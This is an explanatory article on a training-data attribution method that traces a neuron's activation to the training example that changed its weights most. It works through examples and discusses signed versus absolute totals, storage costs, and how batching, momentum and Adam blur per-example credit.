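# Explaining a neuron's activation by the training example that changed it most

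## What does it mean to say that a training example shaped a neuron?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a person. It stores what it has learned in a large set of adjustable numbers, and someone reading those numbers would learn almost nothing about why the network labelled one photograph "cat" and the next one "dog". The field of explainable AI tries to provide such reasons. Most of its methods examine the trained network. A smaller group, called training data attribution, tries to trace a given behaviour back to the examples the network learned from.

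*Explainability via Responsibility* (Khadivpour and Guzdial, 2020) proposed using a neural network's individual neurons to choose a training example that explains its output. While the network trains, a program records how much each example changes each neuron. When the trained network receives a new input, the program finds the neuron that responds most strongly and shows the user the example that changed that neuron most. The user then has to work out how that example, which might be a photograph or a film review, relates to the new input.

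### Units, weights and one step of training

A neuron, or unit, is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. The sum is the unit's pre-activation. A fixed function then turns the pre-activation into the activation, which is the number the unit passes on. For inputs x₁ to xₙ:

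z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = σ(z)

z is the pre-activation, a is the activation, and σ is the fixed function. A common choice of σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input (for a photograph, the brightness of its pixels), the last produces the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden. Networks for images are often convolutional, which means that a unit is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies to every patch of the image. A filter therefore produces a grid of activations for each image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) reports that the image network it examines evaluates each unit hundreds of times per image.

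Training begins with weights that are more or less random. The program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the label, and condenses the mismatch into one number, the cost. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the cost. For a single weight and a single example, the simplest form of the rule is:

Δw = −η · x · δ

Here x is the input that arrives through this weight, and the learning rate η is a small constant that the person running the training picks. The unit's error signal, δ, is the rate at which the cost rises as the unit's pre-activation rises. Backpropagation computes δ for every unit, starting at the output and going back layer by layer.

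A university handout, *Backpropagation Worked Example*, calculates a training step for a network with three inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. The inputs are 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The label is 1, and the network's output is 0.6506, which is too low. Backpropagation gives the first hidden unit an error signal of −0.00212. Its first weight therefore increases by 0.00212 times the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.1 would raise it from 0.1 to 0.100212. The second weight rises by half as much because its input is half as large, and the third falls because its input is negative. If the network then received the same example again, these changes and the change to the bias would raise the unit's pre-activation by about 0.0007. At the smallest scale, an example shapes a neuron by changing its weights and bias in this way, and training consists of a very large number of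 such steps.

Since the rule is a multiplication, a factor close to zero makes the change tiny. The chapter *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, in the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, explains that a weight learns slowly when little input comes through it, and usually also when its unit has saturated, which for a sigmoid means an activation near 0 or 1. An example that the network already gets right also changes the weights very little, because there is hardly any error to send back. Large changes tend to come from examples that the network gets badly wrong.

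### Three questions about one unit

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch. Someone who asks why could mean at least three things.

Someone may want to know which part of the photograph activated the unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, use this picture to point out that a strong response does not show whether the bird or the branch caused it. Saliency methods address this problem by estimating how much each pixel matters, for instance by computing how the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. These methods need only the trained network and this photograph.

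Or they may want to know which images activate the unit most. They can find out by running a large collection of images through the trained network and sorting them by the unit's activation. Researchers call the images at the top of the list the unit's maximally activating examples. The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat one image after another while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen and colleagues report that researchers studying artificial networks commonly look at the nine images with the highest activation. *DUNE* (2026), a method for units that respond to several unrelated things, still starts by collecting the top activations from a set of images. The method also works for text. One technique that *Circuit Insights* (2025) takes as a baseline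 for language models stores a unit's 1,000 strongest activations and draws 15 passages from them to use in describing the unit.

Maximally activating examples have known weaknesses. The collection may lack the images that would excite the unit most. The top nine images may also show only one of the kinds of thing the unit responds to; Nguyen and colleagues mention a face-detecting unit that responded to lions' faces as well as human ones. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) adds that high-scoring images may not form a coherent summary, and so favours computing an artificial image that maximises the activation.

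A subtler problem with judging a description by the top images alone is that a description can fit them all and still be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds only to dogs and cats. "Pet" is the right description, but "animal" fits all the top images equally well. The mistake shows up only when someone checks images of other animals, such as bears and flamingos, which don't activate the unit.

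Still, looking at the images that activate a neuron most takes little compute and requires no knowledge of how the network was trained. The images can come from the training data, a test set or an unrelated collection.

Finally, they may want to know which training examples made the unit what it is. The finished weights do not show this. A weight of 0.47 may have reached that value in one large step or in ten thousand small ones, some in opposite directions. Somebody has to record the steps during training or estimate afterwards what each example contributed. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) write in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that language model researchers can often describe what a component computes but lack tools for tracing it back to the data that caused it to form.

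The images a unit responds to most are not necessarily the ones that formed it, even when the unit has only two inputs.

In this example, the unit should output 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. The first input measures how pointed the animal's ears are, and the second measures how visible its whiskers are, both from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the unit has no bias and its activation equals its pre-activation. The cost is half the squared difference between the activation and the label, so the error signal is the activation minus the label. The learning rate is 0.1, and the weights start at 0.5 for ears and 0.4 for whiskers. Training uses one photograph of an ordinary cat, then one of a cat with folded ears, each shown once.

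| Training photograph | Inputs (ears, whiskers) | Activation when shown | Error signal | Change to ear weight | Change to whisker weight | Activation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1, 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.010 | +0.010 | 0.979 |
| Cat with folded ears | 0, 1 | 0.41 | −0.59 | 0 | +0.059 | 0.469 |

The ordinary cat activates the trained unit about twice as much as the cat with folded ears does. But the cat with folded ears changed the unit almost three times as much, 0.059 against 0.020 in total, because the unit's first response to it was so far off. So the unit's maximally activating example, the ordinary cat, is not the example that changed it most.

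The problem is worse when a photograph is mislabelled. Suppose a third photograph shows another ordinary cat but is labelled "not a cat". The activation is 0.979 and the target is 0, so both weights drop by about 0.098. This mistake changes the unit more than the two correctly labelled photographs did together, and all of that change makes the unit respond less to cats.

Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In *Responsibility*, a revised account of the method, Khadivpour, Banerjee and Guzdial (2022) trained a small network three times on handwritten digits and looked at the images that had pushed its output units upwards the most. These images mostly had the right label for the unit, but they tended to look unusual. This is an impression from looking at the pictures rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect from the update rule. Khadivpour and colleagues likewise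 expected mislabelled images to rank high.

### A question from game design

The idea comes from Khadivpour and Guzdial, who work on software that helps people make games at the University of Alberta. They started with an editor in which a person and an AI agent build a Super Mario Bros. level together. The agent receives a section of the unfinished level, a grid 40 squares wide and 15 high, and adds pieces such as ground, a pipe or an enemy. The person then keeps or deletes the additions, which can be a hard choice without some idea of why the agent made them. For example, if the agent puts a Goomba (a small walking enemy) in mid-air, the person may not know whether it is a mistake or the first piece of a larger structure.

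They wanted the agent to answer the question "What did you learn that led you to make that decision?" They credit the question to Cook, Colton and colleagues (2019), in *Framing In Computational Creativity*, a survey of how creative software can give its audience a narrative context for its actions. To answer it, their program would find what they called the most responsible training instance, then show the designer the finished level it came from, as a rough picture of where the agent was heading. A designer who saw Goombas in a matching arrangement there might decide to leave the floating Goomba alone.

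Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, traced predictions back to the training points "most responsible" for them. Three years later, Khadivpour and Guzdial also used the word "responsible", and mistakenly believed that theirs was the first work in explainable AI to focus on a model's training data. Koh and Liang estimated how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the data, whereas Khadivpour and Guzdial recorded each example's effect during the actual training run.

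Khadivpour and colleagues correct the claim in their 2022 revision. They credit Koh and Liang with pioneering the use of training data in explanations, and present their own method more narrowly as the first of its kind to derive explanations from inspecting what a model learned during training. The record depends on the particular run, so training again on the same data in a different order can bring a different example to the top. In 2020 they called this a "quirk", but by 2022 they considered it a strength, because they thought an explanation should reflect how that particular model came to be.

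The example on the designer's screen explains what the network did only if four assumptions hold. Each change the program records must come from a single training example. An example that changed a unit a lot must matter for that unit's activation on the new input. A single unit must mean something, so that explaining it explains part of what the network did. And training without the example would have to produce a different unit.

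## How is the most altering example found, and how does it become an explanation?

The method mostly consists of recording how far each training example has moved each weight in the network. Khadivpour and Guzdial set out one version of the rules for doing this in 2020, and Khadivpour and colleagues set out another in 2022. The two versions can yield different examples from the same training run.

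### The procedure

Both versions follow the same outline:

1. Before training, open an account for every pair of a weight and a training example, with a balance of zero.
2. Train the network on one example and measure the change in every weight.
3. Add each change to the account that this example has with that weight. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.
4. For each weight, find the example with the largest account and store its ID number.
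5. Run the trained network on the new input and find the most active unit.
6. Look up the example stored for that unit and show it to the user.

In pseudocode:

```
# Before training
for each weight i and each training example m:
    account[i][m] = 0

# During training
for each training step:
    m = the example for this step
    old = a copy of all the weights
    train the network on example m
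    for each weight i:
        change = weight[i] - old[i]
        account[i][m] += change          # 2020 version
        # account[i][m] += |change|      # 2022 version

# After training
for each weight i:
    top[i] = the m with the largest |account[i][m]|

# For a new input
run the network on the input
# 2020 version:
    f = the most active filter
    answer = the m that occurs most often in top[i], over all weights i in f
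# 2022 version:
    i = the "most activated weight"
    answer = top[i]
```

Training usually goes through the whole data set several times, so each example adds to its running total more than once. The program has to keep every example's total until training ends, because an example in second place after one pass may have the largest total after the next.

In step 6, the program needs a rule for choosing one example from many stored IDs, because a unit has many weights and the example with the largest account may differ from weight to weight. This rule is one of the differences between the versions.

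### The 2020 version: a vote among the weights of a filter

Khadivpour and Guzdial's agent for building Mario levels uses a network and training data from *Co-Creative Level Design via Machine Learning* (Guzdial, Liao and Riedl, 2018). In that study, 84 people each built levels with two of three earlier AI partners while the editor logged every addition and deletion. The logs gave 1,501 training examples, each containing a section of an unfinished level, the AI partner's additions to it, and a score. The score depended on whether the participant would rather use that partner again than the other one, with a small penalty for each addition the participant deleted.

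The network's input has 34 numbers for each of the 600 squares in the section, one for each kind of piece that could be there. Its output has only 32 numbers per square, because the agent cannot place Mario or the flag at the end of the level. Zhou and Guzdial (2021) explain in *Toward Co-creative Dungeon Generation via Transfer Learning* that each output number estimates the value of adding a particular piece at a particular place. The input passes through three convolutional layers and then a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

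For each convolutional filter, Khadivpour and Guzdial store an array of the same shape that holds a training example's ID in place of each weight. They call these arrays MRIN-Conv1, MRIN-Conv2 and MRIN-Conv3. MRIN stands for "Most Responsible Instance for each Neuron", where "neuron" means a single weight.

| Convolutional layer | Filters | Shape of each filter | Weights per filter | Weights in the layer |
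|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 × 4 × 34 | 544 | 4,352 |
| Second | 16 | 3 × 3 × 8 | 72 | 1,152 |
| Third | 32 | 3 × 3 × 16 | 144 | 4,608 |

They train on one example at a time so that each change can be matched to a single example, although their optimiser, Adam, complicates this by carrying part of earlier updates into later ones. The accounts keep the sign of each change. The program takes absolute values only after training, so an example that pushed a weight a long way down counts as much as one that pushed it equally far up.

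The first layer turns each new section of a level into eight grids of 600 activations, one grid per filter. The program picks the filter whose grid has the largest magnitude. The description doesn't specify whether this means the highest single value or the largest sum, which could select different filters. For example, a filter that responds moderately to empty sky might have the largest sum, while one that responds strongly to a single pipe has the highest single value.

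The chosen filter's array holds, for each of its 544 weights, the ID of the example that moved that weight most. The program then returns the most common ID. Suppose example 12 moved 60 weights the most, example 7 moved 59 the most, and the rest are scattered among many other examples. The program returns example 12, which accounts for 11% of the weights, even if example 7 moved its 59 weights ten times as far. Khadivpour and Guzdial justify the rule by saying that the returned example most frequently affected the majority of the filter's weights, but the most common ID can fall far short of a majority.

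The arrays are fixed once training ends, so a given filter always leads to the same example, whatever the new input is. In their evaluations, Khadivpour and Guzdial looked up examples only in the first layer, which has eight filters. At most eight of the 1,501 training examples could therefore appear as explanations, unless the program broke ties at random. Explanations also repeat in the 2022 paper, where a small network for recognising clothes misclassified seven pullovers as coats, and six of the seven led to the same training image.

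### The 2022 version: the "most activated weight"

Khadivpour and colleagues define the method with four formulas. Here i is a weight, m is a training example, and w′ is the weight after the training step:

Δwᵢ = |wᵢ′ − wᵢ|

Rᵢ[m] += Δwᵢ

respᵢ = maxₘ(Rᵢ)

yᵢ = g(xᵢ, wᵢ)

The first two lines add the size of each change to the example's account, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. The third line is meant to identify the example most responsible for the weight, but it mistakenly uses max, which returns the largest balance, such as 0.95. It should use argmax, which returns the example with that balance. The surrounding text makes clear that the example is the intended result.

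The fourth formula is a bigger problem. It treats yᵢ as the output of a single weight after the activation function g, and the program is supposed to find the weight with the largest output. But only units have activations. The paper also mentions choosing neurons to focus on, so there are at least two ways to carry out the instruction. A programmer could find the most active unit and combine the accounts of all its weights, or find the single weight whose product with its input is largest.

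| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the account | Change with its sign | Size of the change |
| Absolute values | Taken once, after training | Taken at every step |
| Examples per training step | One | One or more, each credited with the full change |
| Sought in the new input | Most active filter in a layer | "Most activated weight" in a layer or the whole network |
| Example shown | Most common ID among the filter's weights | Largest account with that weight |

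### Signed and absolute totals can pick different examples

An invented case shows how much these details matter. A unit has two weights, both starting at zero. The network sees three training examples, A, B and C, twice each.

| Step | Example | Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | B | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 3 | C | 0 | +0.25 |
| 4 | A | −0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | B | +0.10 | +0.05 |
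| 6 | C | 0 | +0.05 |

The finished weights are 0.35 and 0.45. The accounts look like this:

| Example | Signed: weight 1 | Signed: weight 2 | Signed: both | Absolute: weight 1 | Absolute: weight 2 | Absolute: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Summed over both weights, A has the largest absolute total and B has the largest signed total. A changed the unit more than B and C combined, but its second change reversed nine tenths of its first. Similarly, someone who walks 50 steps north and then 45 steps south has taken 95 steps but is only 5 steps from the start.

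Signed totals have a useful property that absolute totals lack. If every change belongs to one example, a finished weight equals its starting value plus all the signed totals:

final wᵢ = initial wᵢ + Sᵢ(A) + Sᵢ(B) + Sᵢ(C)

Sᵢ(A) is A's signed total for weight i. For weight 1 this gives 0 + 0.05 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.35, so the signed totals split the finished weight into one part per example. The absolute totals for weight 1 add up to 1.25, which doesn't match any value in the trained network.

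Absolute totals measure how much the network had to adjust to an example during training. An example that pulls a weight back and forth may be unusual or mislabeled, and signed totals could hide it. A may also have had an effect even though its two pushes nearly cancel, because the network computed the updates for B and C in between, using weights that A had already moved. Still, signed totals seem the better starting point for explaining why the unit has its weights, because A's large absolute total comes mostly from changes that cancelled each other.

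The program should take the absolute value of each weight's net change before adding the changes together. Otherwise, an example that raised one weight by 0.30 and lowered another by 0.30 would have a total of zero, although it moved both weights.

C can also be selected. Suppose the new input is (1, 1), so that the products of weight and input are 0.35 and 0.45. If a programmer takes "most activated weight" to mean the one with the largest product, they will choose weight 2, which C changed the most under both ways of counting. The vote from the 2020 version would end in a tie for this unit, because weight 1 counts for B and weight 2 for C. A user could see A, B or C as "the most responsible example" for the same unit, input and training run.

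The 2022 paper does not seem to use absolute totals throughout. In its appendix, Khadivpour and colleagues train LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, and report the accounts for its last layer. The accounts have a mean of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a standard deviation of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 490,000 times the mean. The layer has 850 weights and the data set has 60,000 images, which makes 51 million accounts. If these were absolute totals, they would all be zero or higher, and their standard deviation could be at most about 7,100 times their mean. The figures make sense only if positive and negative entries were cancelling. Khadivpour and colleagues say they used absolute changes for another experiment in the same appendix, a search for mislabelled images.

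### Which layer, which units, which direction

Whoever applies the method has to make several decisions that the formulas don't settle, and the choice of layer is probably the most important. Khadivpour and Guzdial used the first convolutional layer for their Mario levels because it works most directly on the arrangement of pieces. Khadivpour and colleagues also used the first layer to look for mislabelled clothes, since they expected to find most of the distinguishing features there. For classification, they suggest using the units that belong to a particular class. In a network that classifies digits, these are in the last layer, where one unit stands for "3" and another for "5".

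The search can also cover the whole network, but this assumes that activations in different layers are comparable, which they often are not. The leaky ReLU in the Mario network, for example, passes positive sums on unchanged, so its activations have no upper limit. If one layer produces values around 100 and another produces values around 1, a search for the largest activation will keep returning units from the first layer, regardless of how much they contribute to the answer.

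A user can also consider more than one unit. Khadivpour and colleagues note that a prediction depends on a complicated combination of activations, and propose selecting all the unusually high ones. Each may lead to a different training example, so the user must choose among them or look at them all. The 2020 paper also suggests showing several levels, or levels from other layers, as future work.

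Khadivpour and colleagues also experimented with tracking increases and decreases separately for each pair. In the invented example, A would rank first in both lists, with 0.50 for increases and 0.45 for decreases. A user would see from the two lists that A had pushed the unit both ways, which they could not tell from either kind of total alone.

Their digit network shows why the direction of the change matters. They found that the images that had produced the largest decreases in each output unit were of other digits that resembled the unit's own. A handwritten 5, for example, can lower the weights of the unit for "3" when the network is about to mistake it for a 3. Such a 5 may well have shaped the unit, but a user who sees it as the explanation for the answer "3" will probably assume that the network learned to answer "3" from it, when it learned not to.

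The Mario program selects filters by the magnitude of their output, regardless of sign, so it can choose one with strongly negative values. Khadivpour and Guzdial recognise that such a filter might be giving a strong signal against an action, and they suggest treating positive and negative values separately.

### How large the table becomes

The accounts form a table with one row for each weight and one column for each training example. LeNet-5 is tiny by current standards, but its table is not. *LeNet* (1998), a reference page on the network, lists the number of weights in each layer, counting biases. With 60,000 training images and four bytes for each account, the table comes to almost 15 gigabytes:

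| Layer of LeNet-5 | Weights and biases | Accounts | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 156 | 9,360,000 | 37 MB |
| Second convolutional | 2,416 | 144,960,000 | 580 MB |
| Third convolutional | 48,120 | 2,887,200,000 | 11.5 GB |
| First fully connected | 10,164 | 609,840,000 | 2.4 GB |
| Last fully connected | 850 | 51,000,000 | 204 MB |
| Whole network | 61,706 | 3,702,360,000 | 14.8 GB |

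The network's weights take up about a quarter of a megabyte. The table is 60,000 times as large because it holds one number per weight for each image. The program needs the full table until training ends, and can then replace it with 61,706 IDs.

Choosing a layer in advance makes the table much smaller. The last layer needs 51 million accounts, and a single output unit, with 84 weights and a bias, needs 5.1 million. If the user only wants absolute totals for whole units, the program can shrink the table further by adding up the sizes of the changes across a unit's weights at every step and keeping just the sum. LeNet-5 has 236 units and filters, so this takes about 14 million accounts instead of 3.7 billion. This doesn't work for signed totals, because the program has to let the changes to each weight cancel before it takes absolute values.

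The Mario network's three convolutional layers have 10,112 weights, so with 1,501 examples its table has about 15 million entries, one for each pairing of a weight and an example. Khadivpour and Guzdial store no lookup arrays for the fully connected layer. If the grid stays 40 by 15 squares throughout the network, that layer has about 369 million weights and would need 550 billion entries, or over two terabytes.

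Pfahler and Morik (2021), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, developed a closely related method that saves every update separately. For a new input, their program calculates what each saved update adds to the sums in a chosen layer, then adds up these signed amounts for each training example. The ranking of training examples therefore depends on the new input, which the fixed lookup arrays do not allow. They tested the method on VGG-16, an image network whose weights take up 129 megabytes in their version, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The 11,685 saved updates took up 1.5 terabytes. Saving them made training take more than five times as long, and each explanation took ten minutes, largely because the program had to read the updates back from disk.

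Training on many images at a time kept the number of updates down. With one image at a time, 35 passes through the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 would require 1.75 million updates and an archive of about 226 terabytes. A table of running totals for the same network would need about 6.5 terabytes, however many passes the training took.

Much of this storage is avoidable, because plain gradient descent computes each weight change from an input and an error signal. For a fully connected layer with 120 inputs and 84 units, a program can save the 120 inputs and 84 error signals, 204 numbers in all, and later recompute all 10,080 weight changes. Pfahler and Morik suggest compressing their archive this way, but they stored the updates uncompressed in their experiments.

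*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) goes further and compresses the inputs and error signals while the network trains. The tool multiplies them by small random matrices and stores only the result, called a sketch. When Nautival fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters, recording the sketches and some additional statistics added 2.6% to the training time, but the tool covered only the small sets of extra weights that this kind of fine-tuning adds to the model. Sketches approximately preserve how similar the updates from two examples are, which is enough to estimate which training examples affected an output. But the random matrices mix the units of a layer together, so a program can't simply read from a sketch how far an example moved a particular weight, and the lookup method needs that information. Keeping a full record for every weight therefore still takes a lot of computing resources,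 even though recording what each example did now takes few for some purposes.

### From an ID to something a person can read

The lookup returns an ID number, which then has to be turned into something to show. In the Mario editor, the program shows the finished level from the session that the ID belongs to.

The finished level contains much more than what changed the filter. A filter in the first layer covers four by four squares at a time, and the training example was a section of the level while it was still being built. The person or the AI partner may have added half of the finished level afterwards. A designer might therefore attribute the agent's move to a row of Goombas that was not in the training example.

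This step is simpler with photographs. Khadivpour and colleagues place the training image next to the new one, presenting it as the image from which the network learned its answer. In one of their examples, the network misclassifies a dark cat as a dog, and the program shows a training photograph of a dog against a dark background. They think the network may have responded to the darkness in both pictures. To support this, they use LIME, a separate method that marks the parts of an image that mattered for a prediction.

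The training photograph alone would not have shown the user which similarity matters, because the two animals might also share a pose, ear shape or fur texture. The table also records which unit the program looked up, whether the example raised or lowered that unit's activation, and how much larger its effect was than the next example's, but the user doesn't see any of this.

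## Can a weight change be credited to a single example?

The lookup method assumes that each change in its record comes from one training example. This is exactly true when the program trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, because each step uses only that example's gradient (how fast the loss changes with each weight).

The credit is exact only as a record of how much each step changed the weights, because earlier examples produced the weights each step starts from and so affect its size. In the example with two cat photographs, the folded-ear cat came second and raised the whisker weight by 0.059. If it had come first, the increase would have been 0.060. The actual increase was smaller because the ordinary cat had already moved the unit slightly towards the right answer.

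### One change, many owners

Most networks train on batches, which lets a graphics processor work on many examples in parallel. The program computes the gradient for each of, say, 128 images, averages the gradients and changes the weights once. The record then holds one weight change that could be credited to any of the 128 images.

Khadivpour and colleagues credit every member of the batch with the whole change. Suppose the two cat photographs form a batch, with the weights again starting at 0.5 for ears and 0.4 for whiskers and a learning rate of 0.1:

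| | Ear weight | Whisker weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat's part of the average | +0.005 | +0.005 | 0.010 |
| Folded-ear cat's part of the average | 0 | +0.030 | 0.030 |
| Change in the network | +0.005 | +0.035 | 0.040 |
| Credit to each photograph under the 2022 rule | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.040 |

The photographs get equal credit, although three quarters of the change came from the folded-ear cat. That cat also gets credit for raising the ear weight, which it couldn't have done because its ear input is zero. Examples can also wrongly get no credit. If two examples in the same update push a weight equally hard in opposite directions, the weight doesn't change and neither example is credited.

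Several passes through the data can correct some of this, provided the program reshuffles the examples so that each one meets different neighbours every time. With signed totals, an example's own pulls add up from pass to pass while its neighbours' pulls partly cancel. If all gradients are about the same size and otherwise unrelated, the ratio of an example's own signal to the noise from its neighbours is roughly

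√(number of passes ÷ (batch size − 1))

For 35 passes with batches of 128, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.5, so the noise is about twice as large as the signal. An example with a very large gradient would still stand out, but chance would determine most of the ranking. Totals of absolute changes are less reliable, because the effects of the other examples in each batch can't cancel out.

Two groups found equal credit unusable in practice. Pfahler and Morik report that sharing credit equally within ordinary batches "yields unusable values". *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a 2023 blog post about small language models, reports that a first attempt to match weight changes to whole batches of 20 passages found no discernible relationship between the changes and the text. The model made five passes through its data, which again gives a ratio of about 0.5.

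Khadivpour and colleagues warn that equal credit depends on the choice of optimiser and "may not always be appropriate". They avoided the problem in their main experiments by using batches of one example. They trained their image classifiers this way with stochastic gradient descent, so the credit there should be exact.

### Momentum and Adam carry old gradients forward

Training on one example at a time isn't enough if the optimiser remembers earlier examples. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, keeps a running sum of gradients, called the velocity, and moves the weights by that sum:

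velocity = 0.9 × old velocity + gradient

change in weight = −learning rate × velocity

This example reuses the whisker weight, which starts at 0.4, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a velocity of zero. The first photograph shows the folded-ear cat. The second shows a dog with floppy ears (0) and faintly visible whiskers (0.5), and the unit should output 0 for it.

| Step | Photograph | Gradient | Velocity | Recorded change | Part from this photograph | Part from the one before |
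|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folded-ear cat | −0.600 | −0.600 | +0.0600 | +0.0600 | 0 |
| 2 | Dog | +0.115 | −0.425 | +0.0425 | −0.0115 | +0.0540 |

The dog example lowered the whisker weight by 0.0115, but momentum left over from the cat example raised it by 0.054. A program that compares the weights before and after each step will credit the dog with raising the whisker weight by 0.0425, which is wrong in both size and direction.

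The cat's effect on the weight continues after that, shrinking by a tenth at every step. Over a long run it adds up to ten times the first change, and nine tenths of that total is credited to the examples that come next. If the program shows the examples in the same order on every pass, the same examples are wrongly credited each time, and more training won't correct the error.

Momentum is simple enough to undo. With a constant learning rate, a gradient g contributes this much to the finished weight:

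−learning rate × g × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …)

The bracket has one term for each step from the example's own step to the last. This gives 0.06 × 1.9 = 0.114 for the cat and −0.0115 for the dog. They add up to 0.1025, exactly how far the weight moved. But the program has to save the gradients, because comparing the weights before and after a step isn't enough.

Adam is harder to untangle. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradients and one of their squares. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, write its update as follows:

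mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Here g is the current gradient, η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂. The average m carries old gradients forward much as momentum does. Dividing by √v adds a second problem, because an example's effect now depends on how large earlier gradients were. One very large gradient can shrink the steps taken on the next thousand or so examples.

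Standard Adam also rescales both averages to correct for their starting at zero. At the first step, the size of the gradient then cancels out almost completely, so every weight with a clearly nonzero gradient moves by about the learning rate. Whether the ordinary cat or the folded-ear cat came first, it would get the same credit for the whisker weight, although one gradient is six times the other.

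Khadivpour and Guzdial trained their Mario network with Adam and batches of one, so their explanations mix examples in this way. For example, a section without Goombas gives a gradient of zero to a weight applied to the Goomba entries of a level. But if the previous section was full of Goombas, Adam will keep moving the weight, and the program will credit the section that has none. That credit can be about nine tenths of what the Goomba section received. This matters less if the mixed-up examples come from the same design session, because the designer sees the same finished level either way.

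When gradients are unrelated and similar in size, Adam's running average mixes examples about as badly as splitting credit equally among a batch of five. The 2020 record therefore probably still contains some information about individual examples, especially if training made many passes in varying order. But its top-ranked example could be a neighbour, in training order, of the one that changed the neuron most.

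Research on related methods suggests that the optimiser matters a great deal. Ding and colleagues compared the contributions that examples made under Adam with estimates that assume plain gradient descent. They found a correlation of only 0.11, but also report 0.74 for how well such estimates track changes in the model's performance. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested estimates against real retraining with one example removed from one step. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a change that no example causes. For a small convolutional network trained on digits, following AdamW's averages through the run raised the rank correlation from 0.12 to 0.51. For the language model GPT-2, it rose from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried. Both papers measure effects on the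 model's loss, whereas the lookup method measures movements of weights, so we can't infer from these numbers how often the Mario program picked the wrong level.

Credit can be assigned under Adam, but doing so involves a choice. Ding and colleagues treat the optimiser's state as fixed at each step, which makes the contributions add up. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' (2026) data attribution library, *dattri-LLM*, calculates the step Adam would have taken if one example had supplied the whole gradient. The formula still includes the old average m, so using these steps as credit would again credit the example with some of the previous examples' effect.

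### Batches of a single class

For training in batches, Pfahler and Morik credit each update to a class instead of a single example. All the images in a batch have the same label, so the program can still record which class, such as trucks or frogs, a change came from.

This interferes with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each feature using its mean and spread within the batch. Suppose a feature measures how much an image looks like it contains wheels. Three trucks score 8, 9 and 10, and three frogs score 0, 1 and 2. In a mixed batch, normalisation gives the trucks positive values and the frogs negative ones. In a batch of trucks alone, the scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and a batch of frogs alone produces the same numbers, so the next layer can no longer use the feature to tell trucks from frogs.

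The solution is to add "ghost samples", images from all classes that help set the normalisation but don't count towards the loss. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a training step works like this:

1. Take 88 images of one class and add 40 ghost images, four from each class.
2. Pass all 128 images through the network.
3. At each normalisation layer, calculate the mean and variance of the two groups separately.
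4. Combine them so that the 88 images together count as much as one ghost image.
5. Normalise all the images with the combined values.
6. Compute the loss on the 88 images only, and update the weights.
7. Save the update together with the class label.

The combined mean in step 4 should therefore be

(40 × ghost mean + class mean) ÷ 41

The printed algorithm subtracts the two means in the wrong order, which would push the result away from the class mean. It also gives the variance of the 88 images full weight instead of 1/41. Anyone implementing the method should follow the description in the text.

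With the ghosts included, trucks and frogs again get different normalised values, because both groups are normalised with nearly the same mean. The ghosts still somewhat influence the update through the mean and variance, and Pfahler and Morik say only that the updates are "mostly" based on the single class.

To rank individual images, they still divide the credit equally among the members of the batch. They found that single-class batches gave better results than mixed ones, and think this is because images of one class vary less. But a mislabelled or unusual truck gets the same credit as the 87 ordinary images in its batch, even if it caused most of the change. Mislabelled and unusual images tend to produce the largest updates, so equal credit hides the cases where it matters most to tell images apart.

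The researchers trained the image network with plain gradient descent, so each update comes from a single batch. The network reached 82% accuracy, which they acknowledge is not state of the art. Their second network, which classifies graphs of interacting proteins, was trained with momentum of 0.9. Its updates still add up to the final weights, but each one includes part of the gradients from earlier batches, which usually came from other classes.

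### A separate gradient for each example

An averaged gradient is a sum of individual gradients, each divided by the batch size. If the program saves the individual gradients before adding them, it can train on batches and still calculate each example's exact share of the weight change under plain gradient descent. In the batch of two cats, it would record 0.010 and 0.030 instead of crediting both with 0.040.

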